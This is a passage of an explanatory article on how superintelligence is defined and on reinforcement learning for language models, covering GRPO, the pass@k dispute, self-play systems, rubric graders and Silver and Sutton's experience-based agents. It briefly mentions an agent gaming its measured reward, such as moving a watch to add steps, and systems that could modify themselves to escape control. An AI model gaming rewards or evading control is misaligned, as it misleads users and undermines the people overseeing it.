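| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time | Not stated | Yes |

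Most of these definitions don't cover collectives, although companies can run many copies of a model at once.

### Outperforming a whole research field

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" could perform. Its suggested minimum is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

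Genewein and colleagues also compare the machine with groups, so they do not need to separate individuals from collectives. For each task, they consider the best that people could do, either alone or in a group of the ideal size. The strongest chess opponent might be a single grandmaster, but designing an aircraft might take thousands of engineers. They give the example of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, a group about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

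Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years, and 50,000 would put in 500,000. A superintelligence must do better in about one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, 200,000 person-years is 400 million hours. A copy of a model running day and night would work 8,760 hours in that year, so about 46,000 copies, each working at the pace of one expert, would supply the same number of hours. This assumes that the copies can divide the work efficiently, which is easier when checking a large program for errors than when developing a single difficult idea.

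Some tasks can't be done ten times faster, however capable the machine is. To find out whether five years of treatment with a drug prevents dementia, researchers normally have to treat people for five years. A machine could find out sooner only if it could predict the result without the trial. The definition allows some exceptions because it covers "virtually all" tasks, but much of medicine and engineering involves waiting for physical results.

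Without a fixed date for the experts' technology, the standard would keep rising as people's tools and education improved, until the experts could build a superintelligence themselves. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts with the technology of 2010 could not do this in ten years. The actual decade after 2010 ended with GPT-3, although tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts might have progressed faster.

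Fixing the date at 2010 also gives the machine an advantage that has little to do with intelligence, if it can use everything people have discovered since. To predict the shape of a protein, for example, it could run AlphaFold, while the experts would have to invent something similar. This advantage will grow as people discover more.

Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative "human obsolescence" definition that needs no date. Under this definition, a system would be a superintelligence if it did virtually as well alone as together with a large group of people. A system that solved 900 of 1,000 hard problems alone and 950 with human help would not yet qualify, even if people without it could solve only 200.

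They do not adopt this definition, because it could set a much higher standard if people could still improve on the machine's work long after it surpassed them. They also think the name invites a mistake, since people might have nothing to add to the machine's reasoning and still be needed to decide which results are useful and worthwhile.

OpenAI's April 2026 definition sets a similar standard if the AI that helps the smartest humans is the superintelligence itself. Those people could always submit the system's own answer, so the system could outperform them only if their changes made that answer worse. If they have only a weaker assistant, the standard is lower and depends on which assistant they use.

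### Uneven ability

Researchers call a system's abilities jagged when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in late 2025, said the company's systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual contests but were "still spikey". In *Ten years*, the company made the same point about contests but still expected superintelligence to come later, within another ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already.

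Because AI abilities are jagged, it matters how many tasks a superintelligence must excel at. Morris and colleagues say "most", but decline to set a percentage. They expect a good test to require a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since individual people are also bad at some things. They argue that the remaining failures no longer matter in practice once they are rare and specialised enough.

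Any percentage also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. Suppose a test has ten subjects and a system is superhuman in six of them, including mathematics and programming. Its coverage is 60%. If the tester splits mathematics and programming into ten subfields each, and the system is superhuman in all of them, its coverage rises to 24 of 28 subjects, or 86%, although the system has not changed. Benchmarks could easily produce this effect, because subjects with checkable answers are easier to write tests for, and developers can also train models on those subjects with verifiable rewards.

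Counting tasks can also hide a weakness that affects everything else. A system that succeeds at nine steps of a ten-step project 99.9% of the time, but at the tenth only half the time, will complete the project about 49.5% of the time. A person who is 95% reliable at every step will complete it about 60% of the time, despite being worse at nine of the steps. For long projects, a definition based on whole tasks, like that of Genewein and colleagues, is therefore more informative than one based on separate skills.

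### Superintelligence as a fast learner

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, described a different goal in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how. He compared it to a very bright and eager 15-year-old who knows little at first but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thought the success of pretraining had encouraged people to expect a finished mind, although humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

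Suppose system A outperforms everyone in all 1,000 existing occupations but cannot learn a new one, while system B starts out knowing none of them but can master any of them in a week. On the first day, only A meets a performance-based definition of superintelligence, and only B fits Sutskever's description. One copy of B would need about 19 years to learn all the occupations, but 1,000 copies could learn one each and share the results, so B might catch up with A in little more than a week. B would then pull ahead as soon as a new occupation appeared.

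An agent scores higher on the Legg–Hutter measure both for performing well and for learning fast. Morris and colleagues combine the two by counting learning new skills as one of the tasks a general system should perform well.

A definition based on learning has to specify whether "fast" refers to time or to the amount of experience needed. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours, but it needed about 200 lifetimes' worth of games. This hardly mattered in chess, because AlphaZero could generate games quickly by playing against itself. For a doctor or a chief executive, experience is scarce, so the number of attempts matters more than the hours of computation.

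### Whether generality is the right target

Yann LeCun rejects general intelligence as a goal because he does not think people have it. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that humans are specialised for tasks that helped them survive, and think they are general because they rarely notice what they cannot do. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better if it specialises. They therefore propose aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at any important human task, and can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They care more about how quickly it adapts than how many skills it has at any one time.

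Demis Hassabis had already answered the claim about people in December 2025, when he wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is general in the sense that it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. As evidence, he pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747.

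LeCun replied that human brains could carry out only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible ways to sort visual inputs into two categories. In his calculation, the optic nerve has about a million fibres, each either on or off, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Describing them at 32 bits each takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. LeCun accepted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

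The calculation is correct, but it counts every task equally. Almost all of those sorting tasks are arbitrary lists with no pattern, which nobody would want a machine to learn, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives such tasks almost no weight. Hassabis's argument, on the other hand, ignores how long learning takes, and being able to learn something eventually is of little use if it takes a million years.

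LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, which seems right when it comes to defining superintelligence. "Anything important that people do" is nearly as broad as "virtually all tasks". The proposal differs more in what developers would build, because it allows for many specialists that adapt quickly instead of one system that is good at everything. That difference is smaller if a collective counts as one system.

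### Applying four definitions to current models

Under the US order, the strongest public models of December 2026 qualify as Super Intelligence, but so does nearly all other AI. Four of the stricter definitions lead to different answers, or to the same answer for different reasons.

The models arguably meet the definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. They can work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision, and they match an ordinary person at most intellectual tasks. It is less clear whether they could modify themselves in ways that escape control, but the bill requires only the potential to do so and includes systems that someone could easily modify. The case is weaker if "human performance" means specialists' performance.

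Current models do not meet the definition of superintelligence in Levels of AGI, because they do not outperform every skilled person at most tasks. How close they are to meeting it depends partly on what AGI means. Morris and colleagues say that OpenAI's definition of AGI roughly matches their Exceptional level. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, which would put that model about one level below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for the Competent level, two levels below Exceptional, and say that current models are not yet general enough even for that.

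The models are further from the standard of Genewein and colleagues, although AI has begun to do some work on the scale of a team or more. According to the paper, AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the widely used Linux operating system. The paper also lists the proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem. That proof was new, but people had probably spent far less than 200,000 person-years looking for one. A superintelligence would also have to do as well in medicine, business and law.

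Today's models do not meet Sutskever's description because their weights are fixed, so they do not keep improving over months in a job as a new employee does. Better scores on existing tasks could bring them up to the Superhuman level on most of the scheme by Morris and colleagues without changing this. A system that met Sutskever's description might at first score lower than today's models on almost every test.

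## Reinforcement learning added to language models, from 2024

Before 2024, developers used reinforcement learning (RL) mainly to fit language models to human preferences. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained with large-scale RL to write a long chain of thought before answering. This improved performance on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with both more RL and more thinking time per question. OpenAI did not publish the training method.

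The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one in January 2025, along with the weights of its model R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first model with public weights to match o1. DeepSeek also built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. A program checked the final answers, and nobody showed the model how to reason at length. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself on several thousand worked examples before RL. Later studies found that base models already recheck their steps occasionally, so RL may have made this habit more common without creating it.

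RL was still a small part of the training cost when DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek put R1's additional training at $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for the base model. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL on the scale of pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 the stages after pretraining had begun to overtake it.

### GRPO with four answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method its researchers had published in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model was likely to do on a question. GRPO saves that computation by comparing several answers to the same question instead.

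Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times and gets 408, 418, 398 and 428. A program gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. The advantages depend on how many answers in the group are correct:

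| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, A. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, but limits the size of each change. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises the smaller of two products, ρA and A times ρ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε set to 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. The original method also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

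This is a crude way to assign credit. If an answer includes a mistake, corrects it and ends in 408, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many answers, this effect partly averages out. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO favours any kind of step that is more common in successful answers than in failed answers to the same question.

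Developers have since changed the details. The recipe in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) still subtracts the group's mean but drops the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drift.

A group of answers provides no signal if none of them is correct, and such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 96% of its groups of four will contain no correct answer. The model therefore learns least from problems at the edge of its ability, which is one reason to doubt that RL can extend that ability.

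### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

RL clearly raises scores, but a higher score could mean that the model has gained an ability or that it uses an old one more reliably. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model that fails on its first attempt may therefore still solve the problem if given many more.

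Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RL, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 40%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, mainly versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

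The gap grew as training went on. In one run, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
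| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts. A model trained from it by RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's higher score. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 very hard problems from another test and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing almost never works because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

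On MATH500, an easier benchmark, however, most of the RL algorithms tested did slightly raise pass@256. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve, probably because those solutions used methods that the weaker model lacked.

More recent work found the same trade-off. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) reports that, during RL, models stopped finding any verified solution to more problems than they newly solved.

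But a model whose pass@256 falls may still have learned to solve new problems, because the change in that figure reflects problems gained minus problems lost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on it cannot raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of answers the model tries, so that the model fails other problems it could solve before. Early in training, their model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is possible if training makes failed answers less probable,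 which ordinary GRPO does not do when every answer in the group fails.

### Longer training and combined skills

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argued that most experiments had stopped too early. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The model improved most on the tasks it had done worst on before training. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly all of them.

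Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) then tested NVIDIA's models on harder problems. They built *MATH-Beyond* from high-school competition problems that small models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Two versions of the NVIDIA model solved 9 and 11 of the 115 problems that their starting model had failed (7.8% and 9.6%). Some of these successes may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row.

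Better evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model could do beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model 25 ways to transform a string of letters, each with a meaningless name. If f removes repeated letters and g reverses the string, g(f("hello")) is "oleh". They then used RL to train the model on problems that combined two functions, and tested it on functions it had not practised combining.

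Its accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions left both near zero, as did fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems, which never got three-function accuracy above 2.6%. The advantage over the starting model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On combinations of five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

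The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, but only if the model had already learned the game's basic operations. Accuracy on three-number problems was then 35%, compared with about 17% for a model without the RL. *Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with real mathematics problems. After training on pairs of linked problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL.

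Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned to shorten strings of letters by applying fixed rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within its limit of 256 tokens. Before RL, the model solved no problems of the two hardest kinds in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved some of them within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine steps, going straight from "bae" to "a". Its pretraining had never included such shortcuts. RL produced similar shortcuts in a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits, and that model applied one of them to a pattern its training had never required.

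This result depends on the token limit, since the starting model could already carry out each step. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) shows how much such limits matter. It compares 20 published RL models with their starting models and divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts, which come from finishing within the limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. For example, a model might finish 60% of its answers and get 80% of those right before RL, then finish 90% and get 85% of those right afterward. Its score would rise from 48% to 76.5%. By Yang's method, 25.5 points of that gain would come from finishing more often and only 3 from being right more often when finished.

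With tight limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in the models studied. With enough room to finish, reliability accounted for most of it. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points, even though counting a problem as newly solved required only eight failures, a much easier standard to meet than 256. On physics problems, a later ProRL model's entire gain at its training limit came from finishing.

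### What the experiments have in common

The experiments differ most in what the model could already do and what RL trained it to do. Yue et al. and Yang studied models trained on ordinary mathematics and code problems, most of which the starting models could already solve occasionally, so RL could produce most of the increase in reward by making those solutions more frequent. Yuan et al. and Abdulsalam et al. chose problems that required a new combination of known steps, and trained on easier cases in which the combination sometimes succeeded.

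Training a model on separate skills is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills through RL generally failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

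Researchers still disagree about whether RL can get a model to start combining steps. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that RL improved combination only if the model had seen some combined examples before RL. In the main experiment, a model that knew two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles learned through RL when to use each, and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that knew only one way levelled off at 50% to 60%, and none developed the other. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand) goes further, reporting that fine-tuning gives a model the ability to combine steps and RL only maintains it.

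The claim that RL adds nothing to a base model is therefore too strong. RL can combine steps a model already has into new procedures, if the training problems reward the combination and the model sometimes succeeds. No experiment here shows RL supplying a step that the model lacked entirely. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points by adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of RL. Plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

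Even the narrower claim allows for a lot of progress, because each round of training can prepare the model for the next. When a model solves 5% of three-function problems, a group of 16 answers has a 44% chance of containing no correct one. At 30%, that chance falls to 0.3%, so three-function problems have become good training material and developers can move on to four-function problems. Greater reliability is also useful in itself, because one failed step can ruin a long project.

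The models in the dispute have at most about 32 billion parameters, and companies spend far more on RL than these researchers could. The results may not hold for the largest models, which have since proved new theorems.

### Systems that make their own problems

Reinforcement learning needs problems of the right difficulty and a way to check the answers. Go programs got both from self-play, and researchers have tried to reproduce this in several systems for mathematics and code.

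DeepMind described AlphaProof in *Nature* in November 2025. The system writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. DeepMind first trained a network on code, mathematics and human-written Lean proofs. Another model then translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one with a search like AlphaZero's. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The network learned from every proof the checker accepted.

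A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so for a very hard problem AlphaProof generates many variations, such as special cases, and trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed two to three days for each, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

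*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without a collection of problems. The model wrote short programming puzzles and solved them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. For example, a puzzle might give a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and ask for its output when the input is 5. The model received a reward for each correct solution and for each puzzle it wrote. The reward for a puzzle was 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it, or zero if all or none did. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75, so the model did best by writing puzzles it could solve only occasionally. On mathematics and programming tests, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 1.8 percentage points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

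In December 2025, researchers at Meta applied self-play to real software. One copy of a model inserted a bug into an existing program and another had to repair it, with the program's tests used to check the work. This raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by 10.4 percentage points, a larger gain than from RL on human-written bug descriptions.

All three systems began with a network pretrained on human text or code, so "zero" refers to the problems, not the model's knowledge. They also depend on a checker that is nearly always right. A Go program that improves against itself has to become better at Go, but a program that writes its own puzzles could become very good at useless ones.

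### How little a pass-or-fail reward tells the model

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this kind of training supplies very little information. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, for example, that token carries 3.3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 30,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. On average, that result carries at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing than pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

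Reinforcement learning is a very poor way to learn facts. A model can read a ten-digit telephone number once in a text, but if it has to guess the whole number and is told only whether each guess is right, it will need about five billion attempts on average.

The calculation is sound, but some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in text concerns spelling, style and trivia, while the result of an attempt concerns the ability that the developer wants. A model that already has the necessary knowledge may also need very little information to use it better. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at the company Thinking Machines found that RL worked as well when it changed only a tiny set of added weights as when it changed the whole network. Each of the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* also trained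 a small add-on to a model with 120 billion parameters.

This reply fits the evidence that RL mostly improves reliability and recombines existing skills. It is weaker if superintelligence requires a lot of knowledge that is not in the pretraining data. Developers can also make the feedback more informative, for instance by scoring a program on 50 separate tests or letting the model read an error message, which can contain far more than 1 bit.

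### Work that no program can check

Automatic checkers make mistakes, even in mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven ways common checkers fail. One checker rejects "5, 3, 4" when the stored answer is "3, 4, 5", although the order doesn't matter. Another rejects "C" because it requires "C)1000". If errors like these are frequent, training rewards a model for its formatting as well as its mathematics.

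Most valuable work has no such checker. *Grounded Scaling* argues that developers are running out of "external arbitration that text is true" rather than text. It recommends training AI agents in commerce, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. The paper comes from Alibaba, which runs marketplaces, but the point is fair because trade produces many results that nobody has to judge. Training in commerce would not help a model write better history or choose a better research question.

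Developers therefore use other models as graders, often with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for not guessing at a diagnosis and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted. An answer that meets only the first two criteria would get 8 points out of 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model this way. The model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical test, than models trained with a grader that gave only an overall mark. However, HealthBench also uses a model and a rubric to grade answers, so part of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics.

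DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) is stronger evidence, because people can establish whether a proof is correct. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language by finding their faults, starting from proofs that experts had marked. It trained another to check that the faults were real. It then used the grader's marks as the reward for training a model to write proofs. With a great deal of inference compute, the proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Training with a model as the grader can therefore produce performance above that of nearly all people, at least in a subject with a clear standard of correctness.

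A harder problem for superintelligence is that people may be unable to judge work better than their own (the evaluation problem). A rubric lists what its writers already know to be good. If a model proposed an economic policy that no economist would have thought of, for reasons none of them could follow, the proposal might score low on the rubric, and training would then make such proposals rarer.

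Random errors by the judges do less harm to training than consistent biases. Suppose a judge picks the better of two proposals only 55% of the time. If the errors are random, training can still work, but it needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. If the judge consistently prefers proposals that sound confident, more comparisons only train the model to sound more confident.

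One reply is that judging is often easier than doing. People who could not design a jet engine can still see whether one runs. Models can also help people judge. In a 2024 experiment, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and reviewers preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring bugs to those of human experts 63% of the time, although it also reported bugs that did not exist. Such help lets people judge somewhat more than they could alone, but nobody has shown that it is enough to train a system that outperforms a whole research field.

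Developers can also wait for results instead of using judges. This works well for a program that runs in a second, but a company's strategy takes years to produce a result, and that result gives very little information about which of thousands of decisions were good.

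## The case that superintelligence must learn from its own experience, from 2025

Reinforcement learning (RL) already lets language models learn from the results of their own attempts, but mostly on short problems and after long training on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system's own experience should become the main source of progress and will eventually far exceed the human data used today. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman at many of the important ones.

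They give three reasons: developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model; progress from imitation alone is slowing; and existing data can't contain theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet. Estimates of the remaining supply of text support the first reason. The third is weaker than it looks, because a model can sometimes combine published facts into a new one, but it holds for discoveries that depend on an observation nobody has made.

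Silver and Sutton don't think synthetic data from a fixed procedure solves the problem, because a system that keeps improving will outgrow it. Experience can become more demanding as the learner improves, which happens in self-play. Their main example is AlphaProof, which generated 100 million formal proofs, but only after starting with about 100,000 by human mathematicians.

Silver and Sutton expect a change because of how they see the field's history. Earlier RL programs discovered their own strategies, but only in simulations with a precise reward. Language models gained breadth from human data but lost much of this ability to discover. Silver and Sutton want to combine breadth with discovery, and believe that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation.

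### Four features of the proposed agents

An agent of this kind would have a single stream of experience lasting months or years. Most chatbot conversations are separate, so the model gets no feedback on whether its advice worked. A health agent connected to a user's watch could track the user's sleep and activity for many months and adjust its advice. It could also recommend something that makes the user feel worse at first but better months later.

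The agent would act on the world and observe it directly, as well as exchange text with people. Silver and Sutton mention running code, operating a computer through its screen, pointing a telescope and controlling a robot arm in a laboratory. Current models already routinely run code and operate computers.

The agent's rewards would be grounded, meaning that they would come from the consequences of its actions. A person can still give a grounded reward by eating a cake and saying whether it was good, whereas an expert who marks only the recipe is judging how they expect the cake to turn out. The expert might reject an unfamiliar recipe and still enjoy the cake. Silver and Sutton think that rewarding only what experts approve of in advance puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

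The agent could also reason in ways that people don't. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and they expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find better ones. The agent could also plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, for example, a health agent could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversations.

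A thought experiment supports this last feature. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

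The thought experiment shows that somebody has to make the observations, but that doesn't have to be the agent. In 1915 Albert Einstein tested general relativity against an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859. A system with access to the library of 1914 would have had that observation too. But no library in 1725 held the measurements of heat radiation that led Max Planck to quantum theory in 1900. The scientists in the thought experiment also learned their predecessors' theories before overturning them, so the example gives no reason to withhold human knowledge from a machine.

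### A reward that the user can steer

An agent that pursued one fixed signal, such as profit, would be hard to direct towards what each user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines measured signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might be exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish, or a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps for one who wants to improve their fitness.

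In a simplified version of the fitness example, the reward is

R = w₁ × heart + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

where each signal runs from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much it counts. Suppose the weights start at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The agent tries two plans and measures the results.

| Plan | Heart | Sleep | Steps | Reward with the first weights | Reward with the revised weights |
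|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard runs late at night | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Brisk walks in the morning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The agent settles on the night runs, and the user complains of exhaustion. This feedback changes the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent recommends the walks instead. The agent can adjust its advice every day to raise the measured reward without asking anyone, while occasional feedback adjusts the reward itself. A small amount of human data could therefore direct a large amount of independent learning.

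An agent could still game the measured signals, for example by discovering that wearing the watch on the other wrist adds steps. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects, though they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to work. Correction works best when harm appears early and is reversible, whereas a diet that slowly damaged the user's kidneys might get excellent ratings for years.

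### Silver's definition and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to Kahn, Silver wants the company to create a superintelligence that never stops learning and "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

Definitions from Good's in 1965 to that of Genewein and colleagues set a standard of performance and leave open how the system learns. Silver's description adds the condition that the system discover the foundations of its knowledge for itself. A system trained on human text that outperformed whole research fields would be a superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but not on a strict reading of Silver's description. Silver's condition makes it true by definition that a superintelligence must learn from experience. That claim is informative about what human data can achieve only if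 superintelligence means a level of performance.

Ineffable plans to do without human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (2026) describes Silver's vision as AI that learns from experience instead. Kahn writes that purists such as Silver think a superintelligence will have to discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. That position goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, whose leading example began with human proofs.

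The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major funding). In June, when it still had no product, it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Junhyuk Oh, who leads its RL work, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, Kahn (2026) takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research.

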